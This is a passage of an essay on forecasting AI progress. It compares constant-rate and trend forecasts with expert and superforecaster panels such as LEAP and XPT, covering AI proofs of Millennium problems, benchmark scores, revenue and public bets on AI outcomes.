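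Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives a central estimate of about 8% by 2036, with other plausible choices giving 1% to 18%. For 2100, it gives 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. These estimates also depend on what he counted as a trial. Besides calendar years, he tried counting researcher-years and the computing power used to develop AI. Both have grown quickly, so a recent year contains many more trials than a year in the 1960s. If effort doubles every ten years, for example, the next ten years will contain as much effort as all the years before them. Faster growth in researchers or computing therefore makes an early date more likely.

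He varied other inputs too. The number of "virtual successes" sets how slowly the forecaster's estimate falls from the first-trial probability as failures accumulate. Some versions of the model require several separate breakthroughs before AGI arrives, and others assign some probability to AGI being impossible.

It is hard to say what a "first trial" at AGI would have been, or why its chance of success should be very informative about research seventy years later. The model also treats every year without AGI only as evidence that the problem is hard, but each such year also brings better computers and methods, which make success in the next year more likely. Counting computing power instead of years partly answers this objection, since progress in hardware then raises the estimate. Davidson also left out most of the evidence on purpose, so his 8% is best used as a prior for Bayes' rule.

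### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann conjectured where a certain function equals zero. The answer shows how closely the frequency of prime numbers matches what is expected, and the conjecture became the most famous open problem in mathematics. By the end of 2025 it had been open for 166 years. The constant-rate forecast for a solution in 2026 was therefore 1/168, or 0.6%. Over fifteen years it was 15/182, or 8%, and it would reach 50% only in 2192. Counting months instead of years changes the fifteen-year figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

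The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of them. In the late summer of 2025, the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040. A quarter of them gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

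Much of the gap between LEAP's 60% and the constant rate's 8% comes from the question, since six problems were still open and a solution to any of them would count. If each had an independent 8% chance of being solved over fifteen years, the chance of at least one solution would be about 40%.

Many of the panel's low forecasters argued from a base rate, pointing out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That record supports a higher forecast than it might seem to. With a uniform prior and one success in *n* years, the chance of no further success in *m* years is *n*(*n* + 1) / ((*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* + 1)). The table compares the result with LEAP's medians.

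| By the end of | LEAP median: AI solves a problem or substantially helps | Constant rate: anyone solves a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 14% |
| 2030 | 20% | 30% |
| 2040 | 60% | 60% |

The constant-rate column includes solutions without AI, so it should be higher. But the median expert's 60% roughly matched the historical rate, assuming AI would help with almost every major proof by 2040. Some forecasters who gave low probabilities had a better reason for doubting the early dates. They read the question as requiring the Clay Institute to award a prize, which it does only after waiting at least two years from publication.

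On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

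Hardly anyone had forecast this. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that only days earlier the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035. A month before that, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Williams reports that superforecasters on the LEAP panel had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the Metaculus date had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many people on the site don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

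Mowshowitz also reproduces a forecast by Claude, which gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". A constant rate gives about 0.07% for 40 days, so Claude's number would have been reasonable for almost any 40 days since 1859. Its biggest mistake, as it recognised afterwards, was to ignore the possibility that someone was asking because a proof had already appeared.

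### The assumption that failed

The formula assumes that the chance of success is the same in every period. But the 166 years of failure were those of human mathematicians, and by 2026 most new attempts came from machines that hadn't existed for nearly all of that time. For the formula to give even odds of a proof in 2026, that year would have had to contain 167 years' worth of trials.

One surprising proof wouldn't be enough to show this. Events with a 0.6% chance do happen, and a human mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working on his own proof without AI, in a draft of about 900 pages. But the Riemann proof came after a long run of other results. OpenAI's AI settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May. In July, AI solved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Clay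 problems, in September, and released more than 700 results at once in October. A constant rate based on the previous century can't plausibly account for so many results in six months.

Forecasters could have anticipated the change before November. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts that someone asked him, the evening before the announcement, whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years off. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. AI had recently proved a weaker version of the hypothesis that had most of the same consequences for number theory.

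A forecaster who noticed the change could have restarted the count in January 2026. Counting in months gives ten failures by the end of October, and so a 2/13, or 15%, chance of a proof in the last two months of the year. This is more than a hundred times the estimate from the full record. But most of that 15% comes from the uniform prior, which gives AI a 50% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis in its first month. Davidson's method would help, but the forecaster would need to choose a first-trial probability for AI mathematicians, which have no track record.

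Some of LEAP's high forecasters did better by ignoring base rates and looking at the details. They cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. The problem was Navier–Stokes, and AI solved it about twenty months after his statement, though at OpenAI. Scientific American reports that the solution answers the Clay problem as written, but that some experts may regard it as exploiting a loophole. LEAP's forecasters might have argued over whether it counted if the Riemann proof had not followed two months later.

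Traders on Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* were also closer than the panel. In July 2025 they put the chance of a solution between 2025 and 2029 at 55%. A stricter question from Metaculus (2024) required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median forecast, from only 17 forecasters, was December 2035. The gap between the two forecasts may be due as much to the stricter terms as to different views of AI.

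### Level and trend on a capabilities index

Most measures of AI are scores that change gradually, unlike mathematical proofs, which either exist or don't. For these scores, forecasters usually choose between assuming no change and extending a trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of tests, or benchmarks, into a single number for each AI model. Epoch AI designed it to compare models over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to become too easy. Its units are abstract, and a model scores higher by doing well on harder benchmarks.

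On December 18, 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top score, 154, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025). In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Score | Distance below the November record |
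|---|---|---|
| No change | 154 | 20 |
| Trend of 14 points a year | 168 | 6 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 169 | 5 |

Forecasters in January did not yet have the estimate of 14 points a year. Cotra used the figure available then, 15.5 points a year, which would have led to 169 or 170, so her forecast essentially continued the trend. The record was also set seven weeks before the end of the year. By then, a trend of 14 points a year would have reached only about 166 or 167.

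All this assumes that a point on the index means the same in December 2025 as in November 2026, but Epoch AI changed the index in between. Cotra counted 37 benchmarks in January, while later documentation from Epoch AI lists 41. Aigazine reported that Epoch AI also began giving each model one score, based on its best results across all settings. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It now rescales old results to account for the errors, so a raw score of 40.7% becomes about 71%.

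The 154 and the 174 therefore come from different versions of the scale, and the 20-point rise is approximate. But if the changes raised all the old scores, including Gemini 3 Pro's, they would have had to add more than 13 points, almost a full year of progress, for the no-change forecast to be closer to 174 than the trend was. Even an eight-point increase would have put Fable 5.2 below the trend line, but Epoch's newsletter placed it above. Cotra's one-point advantage over the trend is too small to mean anything.

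An index can also rise steadily while something people care about more doesn't change. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee. In November, a forecast of no change would still have been right about whether AI would do this job to an employee's standard.

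### Cotra's early retraction

Cotra raised her software forecast less than two months after making it. She had given only a 20% chance that AI would manage tasks longer than roughly 40 hours. Then METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record holder, and estimated its limit at about 12 hours. In a second post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her forecasts for software "much too conservative" and guessed that AI would manage tasks of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

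Cotra didn't much trust the 12-hour figure, since its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's collection had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. That left too few hard tasks to distinguish a good model from a much better one. She gave more weight to how well the model had done by February. It no longer seemed plausible to her that, after ten more months of rapid progress, AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

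She also had a theory about why the trend might break. Teams routinely divide a month-long project into smaller parts, but a one-hour programming task is hard to share because each step depends on the one before. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some AIs might manage a project while others completed the parts, and together they could handle projects of almost any length. The measured task length could then rise sharply without any single AI improving much. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because people on a large project also rely on a shared understanding that is hard to write down. Still, she concluded that she no longer had a solid trend to rule out the full automation of AI research that year, and she put its probability at about 10%.

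LEAP's forecasters had a similar experience with a stricter version of the test, which requires success 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when their survey opened on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5. Both forecasts roughly matched the long-run trend, in which the task length had been doubling a little less than twice a year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

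By August, when Cotra scored her other predictions in *Hurtling through 2026*, AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. It was furthest ahead in mathematics, where it had solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open research questions. But no AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, which she had also thought unlikely.

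Trend forecasts can be too high as well. Cotra overestimated progress on almost every benchmark she forecast for 2025. But she underestimated the leading AI companies' combined annual revenue, predicting it would grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion when it reached $30.5 billion. Part of that error may have come from her starting figure. A friend of hers put the starting revenue at $6.4 billion, and the same percentage growth from there would have given about $24 billion.

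### When each default fails

No-change forecasts do best over short periods. In *How many problems solved by AI*, Metaculus asked people to forecast how many of the unsolved research problems on Epoch AI's list would be solved by AI by May 1, 2026. The answer was at most one. OpenAI announced its result on the Erdős conjecture less than three weeks after that date. The no-change forecast for the capabilities index also worked for a while after GPT-4 came out, because GPT-4 stayed at the top longer than any other model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

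A correct description of the present can easily be mistaken for a forecast of this kind. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, judged that even the strongest language models were no match for top human forecasters on politics and society. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that he had probably been right then but that the models had since come close to matching them. A reader who had used his 2025 judgment as a guide to 2026 would have been misled.

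Trend forecasts fail when a score approaches its maximum. The best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath rose from about 2% in December 2024 to 40.7% a year later. Another year at that pace would bring it to 79%, and a third year to an impossible 118%. Errors in the original problems made the real maximum about 57%, so the trend would have reached that maximum around May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that models reach the top of most benchmarks within one to three years. After that the score barely moves, and a no-change forecast becomes correct even if AI continues to improve. METR's software test was close to this point when Cotra gave up on her forecast.

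An accelerating trend causes the opposite error. The top score on the capabilities index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15.3 afterwards, according to Aigazine's account of Epoch's data. A forecast that extended the old pace from April 2024 would have been about 12 points too low by the end of 2025. Accelerations are hard to recognise early, because one or two high scores could be noise. To find them, Epoch AI looks for a single date on which the pace changed, but it concedes that real accelerations may be more gradual. Cotra suspected an acceleration in January 2026 and was right to raise her estimate, but the increase, from just under 20 hours to 24, was far too small.

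When the cause of progress changes, as it did in mathematics, the old record becomes much less useful for every kind of status-quo forecast, and it isn't clear what should replace it. After the Riemann proof, traders had to reconsider P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Computer scientists posed it in 1971, so assuming a constant rate gives about a 2% chance of a solution in any one year. Mowshowitz reports that a market on whether it would be resolved before 2028 went from 5% to over 50% in a week. He considered 5% too low and 50% an overreaction. The traders had learned that the old rate no longer applied, but they couldn't work out the new one from a single proof.

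Small errors also grow with the length of the forecast. If the software tasks that AI can complete double in length every six months, they will be four times as long after a year and about 1,000 times as long after five. If they double every seven months, they will be 3.3 times as long after a year and 380 times as long after five. It is hard to tell a six-month doubling time from a seven-month one with only a year's data, yet the five-year forecasts differ by a factor of almost three.

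## How simple defaults scored against experts and superforecasters

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a mix of superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 forecasting questions, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century, and tried to persuade one another. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether people who forecast the near future well agree about long-term risks.

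By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The organisers scored the participants against two rules that need no expertise, one forecasting no change and the other extending the current trend.

### AI and climate technology in the tournament

Both groups underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

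| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though they still gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are not really separate evidence. Someone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong.

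The participants also expected spending on AI training to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year and experts by 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91.4%. Spending takes more than six years to double at 11% a year, less than two and a half at 34%, and about one at 91.4%. Participants who expected such slow growth in spending had a good reason to expect modest test scores too.

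Both groups made the opposite mistake with climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

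The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on both climate questions and less accurate on all four AI questions. In each case they had expected less technological change than the experts did, which helped them on hydrogen but hurt them on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups had almost the same accuracy. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance.

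### Why the simple rules did so well

Individual participants failed to beat either the no-change rule or the trend rule, but the median participant did much better than a comparison group of educated members of the public. That group scored 1.82 standard deviations lower, about the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

The institute says this happened because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. For an unlikely event, such as a nuclear attack, the no-change rule assigns a probability of zero. If nothing happens, the rule gets a perfect score, and a careful forecaster who said 3% gets a slightly worse one. The rule would score terribly if the event did happen, but scores from three years without such an event don't reflect that risk.

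A rule can beat a forecaster overall and still do much worse on AI. As a made-up example, suppose that 34 of the 38 questions are slow-moving and four are fast. The rule is off by one point on each slow question and ten on each fast one, for a total of 74. A forecaster is off by two points on each slow question and three on each fast one, for a total of 80. The rule has a lower total error, although its errors on the fast questions are more than three times as large. Anyone who cares mainly about AI should look at the four fast questions separately, even though four are too few to rank forecasters with much confidence.

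When the institute took the median forecast on each question, accuracy improved by about one standard deviation over the typical participant, which on a bell curve is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule was still weak, and they did not beat the trend rule. Taking a median cancels out errors in different directions but can't correct an error that most people share, and most participants had missed in the same direction on AI and climate technology.

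### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

The organisers had hoped the short-run scores would show whose views on long-run risk to trust. They divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result is weaker than it may sound. A score based on 38 questions is noisy, and noise pushes any real correlation towards zero. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI, so a participant could earn a good score by being right about topics such as hydrogen. The result does rule out, at least for this tournament, the idea that the accurate forecasters were clearly the worried ones or clearly the calm ones. How much short-run success should count in favour of someone's larger view of AI is a separate question.

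The next group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI later published the results. All the questions were about AI and most of the quantities were changing quickly, so the survey is a harder test for a no-change rule than the tournament was.

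The table starts from the best scores after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The last two columns give the distance from the result.

| Test | Start | Median forecast | Result | Median's miss | No-change miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
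| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |

Predicting no change lost on every test, usually by a lot. It came close only on SWE-bench Verified, where the starting score was already high. Some forecasters had predicted scores near 90% there, arguing that scores rise quickly to their ceiling once they begin to climb. Epoch AI found this argument reasonable and wasn't sure why it failed. Together, the models it had tested had solved 87% of the problems at least once.

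The written explanations suggest why people guessed too low on Cybench. Many described the test as hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, which might invite scrutiny by suggesting that a model could help with real cyberattacks.

The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions largely offset each other. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before o3 came out, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. An Epoch AI analyst wrote in May 2025 that he expected the score to clearly exceed 50%, and he now thinks he read too much into o3's sudden jump.

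The starting numbers and results aren't perfectly comparable either. The 24% for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own test of o3, and Epoch AI's version of that test gave 18.7%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July. Gemini 3 Pro set the final RE-Bench score on only five of the seven problems. The no-change rule missed by so much on RE-Bench, Cybench and OSWorld that these differences wouldn't make it accurate there.

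Besides benchmarks, the survey covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would. Both did. Forecasters gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, which also happened. A no-change forecast would have been wrong all three times. OpenAI dropped a fourth rating, for persuasion, so nobody could judge that question.

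A forecast of no change did much better on public opinion. Before the survey, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecaster expected 2% by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. A few people had predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public.

### The revenue forecast

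The forecasters' largest error was on revenue. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

The survey had given forecasters a poor starting figure. It put the three companies' revenue at $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of that came from August 2024. By the end of the year OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. Many forecasters wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, so Epoch AI reworked the forecast from the better figure:

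3 × $6.4 billion = $19.2 billion

That is still $11.2 billion too low. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the old starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The bad starting figure explains some of the error, but even with the right one, a trend forecaster would have had to expect growth to speed up.

The forecasters were also too sure of themselves about revenue. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 57.7% of their revenue ranges did. On RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, about 86% of the ranges contained the answer, so the forecasters were slightly too cautious.

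### Who answered the survey

AI Digest found most of its forecasters through X and its own newsletter, so they were not a representative sample of experts. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of that group had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

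We would expect such a group to overestimate AI, and they did overestimate public concern about it. Their low forecasts for revenue, Cybench and OSWorld are more striking, because people who follow AI less closely would probably have guessed even lower. The survey doesn't show how an average economist or computer scientist would have done. Within the group, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance. The tournament also showed no link between accuracy and views on risk.

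The AI Futures Project, which helped create the survey, judged the combined forecast "about right on benchmarks" in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That judgment is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but generous for Cybench, where the forecast missed by 20 points. The group has since collected forecasts for 2026.

### The panel behind LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, partly to get forecasts from the people policymakers would consult. It plans to survey the panel roughly monthly through 2028. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, describes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists and about four-fifths of the economists are professors. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,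 Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

The professions disagreed less than you might expect from their reputations. The institute compared pairs of expert groups 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 cases (7.8%), compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical of AI than people in the industry. The wide disagreements were between individuals in the same profession.

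In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey, about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25.

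The superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far as the experts, so the gap between the two groups halved. On one question, the superforecasters came to expect faster progress than the experts did. They predicted that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts predicted 2030. Still, three-quarters of the panel stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% moved down by more than one level.

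The same survey produced the panel's date of 2050 for AGI, which assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If it happens, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 50%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance would reach 50% later, somewhere in the late 2050s.

### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

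Late in 2025, panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030.

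A reader of that post pointed out how small the test was. GPT-5.2 had solved five of the fifteen problems. The four best models before it had solved one each, and three different problems between them, so by that count GPT-5.2 added only two problems to what AI could do. The reader has a point about the size of the jump, but the panel had forecast the best score by a single model, and its forecast was far too low. A forecast of no change would have been even lower, at about 7%.

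In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compares the panel's forecasts and his own with later results. He reports that the top FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September 2026, while the median expert on the panel had expected 75% by 2030. Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel, but he expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and AI had reached 40% a year before that.

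The panel's question about the Millennium Prize Problems is harder to grade. After the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, the median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 looks much too low. Williams adds that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster presented a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's on the day of the Riemann announcement.

But some panelists had read the question as requiring a paid prize. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute will not pay yet, because its rules also require mathematicians to understand and broadly accept the proof. The two-year waiting period would delay payment until late 2028 anyway, and LEAP notes that the one prize awarded so far took more than seven years. On that strict reading, a panelist who gave AI almost no chance by 2027 will be right, even if they also believed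 that AI was incapable of this kind of mathematics.

### A vote share reported as a probability

In its first survey, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress through 2030. In the rapid one, AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Panelists then forecast what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, they forecast 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

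Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. A reader of the launch post objected that a forecast of how people will vote is not a probability. If a pollster expects Joe Biden to get 55% of the vote, his chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, not 55%.

Two imaginary panelists show the difference. One believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress and that everyone will recognise it if it comes. She expects, on average, that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The other gives rapid progress only a 5% chance. He thinks that 80% of the panel would choose it if it happened, and that 20% would choose it even if it did not:

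(0.05 × 80%) + (0.95 × 20%) = 23%

Their answers are the same, but one of them thinks rapid progress is more than four times as likely as the other does.

The institute accepted the objection and corrected both the report and the post, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The question is now described correctly, but what panelists believed is still unclear, because some of them probably misread the question too and gave their own probability of rapid progress.

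The unusual question was designed so that the institute could score the forecasts in 2030 by counting the panel's votes, even though people may still be arguing about whether progress was rapid. For the later question about AGI, forecasters give the probability that more than half the panel will agree, which avoids the confusion and can still be scored by counting votes. The dispute concerned only one question and doesn't affect the forecasts of test scores, electricity use and mathematical proofs.

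Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has made a similar complaint about a later survey. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company objects to the word "bullish" for superforecasters' views on when AI will beat them at forecasting, and argues that the full report is more nuanced than the institute's blog post. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but readers should still look up the exact question before using one of these numbers.

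### Where little changed and where much did

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd agreed with them and says they were right. But AI companies' revenue kept beating forecasts. Superforecasters on the panel expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

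These results are compatible, because $100 billion in revenue is only about a third of one percent of the American economy. Revenue could double again and still be hard to see in national statistics. A no-change forecast can therefore be reliable for economic growth even if it is badly wrong about the revenue of the companies that some people expect to drive that growth.

Use of AI at work falls somewhere in between. According to Todd, most panelists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. As with revenue, they started from a bad number. The survey listed the share in late 2024 as 2%, but a later version of the same research put it at about 4.1%. Measured against the revised figure, the doubling they forecast was almost no change.

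For fast-moving quantities, the trend was the better default, but forecasters still had to decide which trend to extend. Todd set many of his early forecasts halfway between the older, slower pace of progress and the faster pace that began in 2024, but the faster pace continued. He also thinks he misread low test scores. He argues that, at a steady rate of improvement, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so anyone who adds two points a year will soon forecast too low. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

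The panel's forecast for junior hiring will test the no-change rule over a much longer period. At the fifteen largest technology companies, the share of new hires with a year of experience or less has fallen from 15% in 2023 to about 7%, and the median expert expects it to stay near that level through 2040.

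## What odds and stakes reveal about belief

LEAP asks its panelists for their probabilities, but people who bet usually announce only the odds and the stakes, so others have to infer how sure they are from those terms.

### The break-even probability

Suppose someone risks a stake *S* to win an amount *W* if an event happens, and she thinks the event has probability *p*. She wins *W* with probability *p* and loses *S* otherwise:

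expected gain = *p* × *W* − (1 − *p*) × *S*

This is zero when *p* × *W* equals (1 − *p*) × *S*. Solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

break-even probability = *S* / (*S* + *W*)

She should expect to make money if she thinks the event is likelier than this break-even probability, and her opponent should expect to if he thinks it is less likely. At even odds, *S* and *W* are equal, so the break-even probability is 50%.

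On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, Remmelt and Marcus announced a bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt pays $5,000 if it doesn't, and Marcus pays $25,000 if it does. The break-even probability of a crash is 5,000 / 30,000, or 16.7%. Both men also said what they believed, which is unusual.

| | Remmelt | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of a crash | About 25% | About 4% |
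| Result if the market crashes | +$25,000 | −$25,000 |
| Result if it doesn't | −$5,000 | +$5,000 |
| Expected gain, by his own estimate | +$2,500 | +$3,800 |

Each bettor expected to come out ahead because he used his own probability of a crash, although they can't both do so. Their expected gains add up to $6,300, the 21-point gap between their probabilities multiplied by the $30,000 at stake. If they had agreed about the chance of a crash, no odds would have let both of them expect to gain.

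Remmelt and Marcus would both have expected a profit at any odds with a break-even probability between 4% and 25%, which was their bargaining range. With Remmelt's stake fixed at $5,000, Marcus could have staked anything from $15,000, where Remmelt would have expected to break even, to $120,000, where Marcus would have. A stake of about $29,500 would have split the expected gain equally. Marcus staked less than that, and so got a slightly better deal than Remmelt.

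If Remmelt and Marcus had not stated their beliefs, a reader could have concluded only that Remmelt put the chance of a crash above 16.7% and Marcus put it below. Someone who was 90% sure of a crash would have accepted Remmelt's side, and so would someone who was 17% sure. A bet reveals an exact probability only if the bettor is willing to take either side at the same odds, which is why Tabarrok wanted Nate Silver to let a coin choose his candidate.

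The bet also covered only part of the two men's disagreement. They defined a crash as at least two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI in 2025 or 2026, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic in either year, and a quarter in which the chipmaker Nvidia earned less than $8.5 billion from data centers. Both AI companies are far above those figures, so Marcus will almost certainly win. But Remmelt's main forecast was a crash by 2029, most plausibly among investors, with customers mostly still paying for their subscriptions. That forecast could prove correct even if he loses the bet and owes Marcus $5,000.

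### Moll's growth bet

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll used the social network X to organise a much larger bet, made up of three separate bets between pairs of people. They bet on whether real GDP per capita in the United States, meaning output per person after inflation, will rise by at least 15% within a single year at some point before the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the parties negotiated in public over two days.

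| Expects fast growth | Stake | Doesn't | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, a philosopher | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
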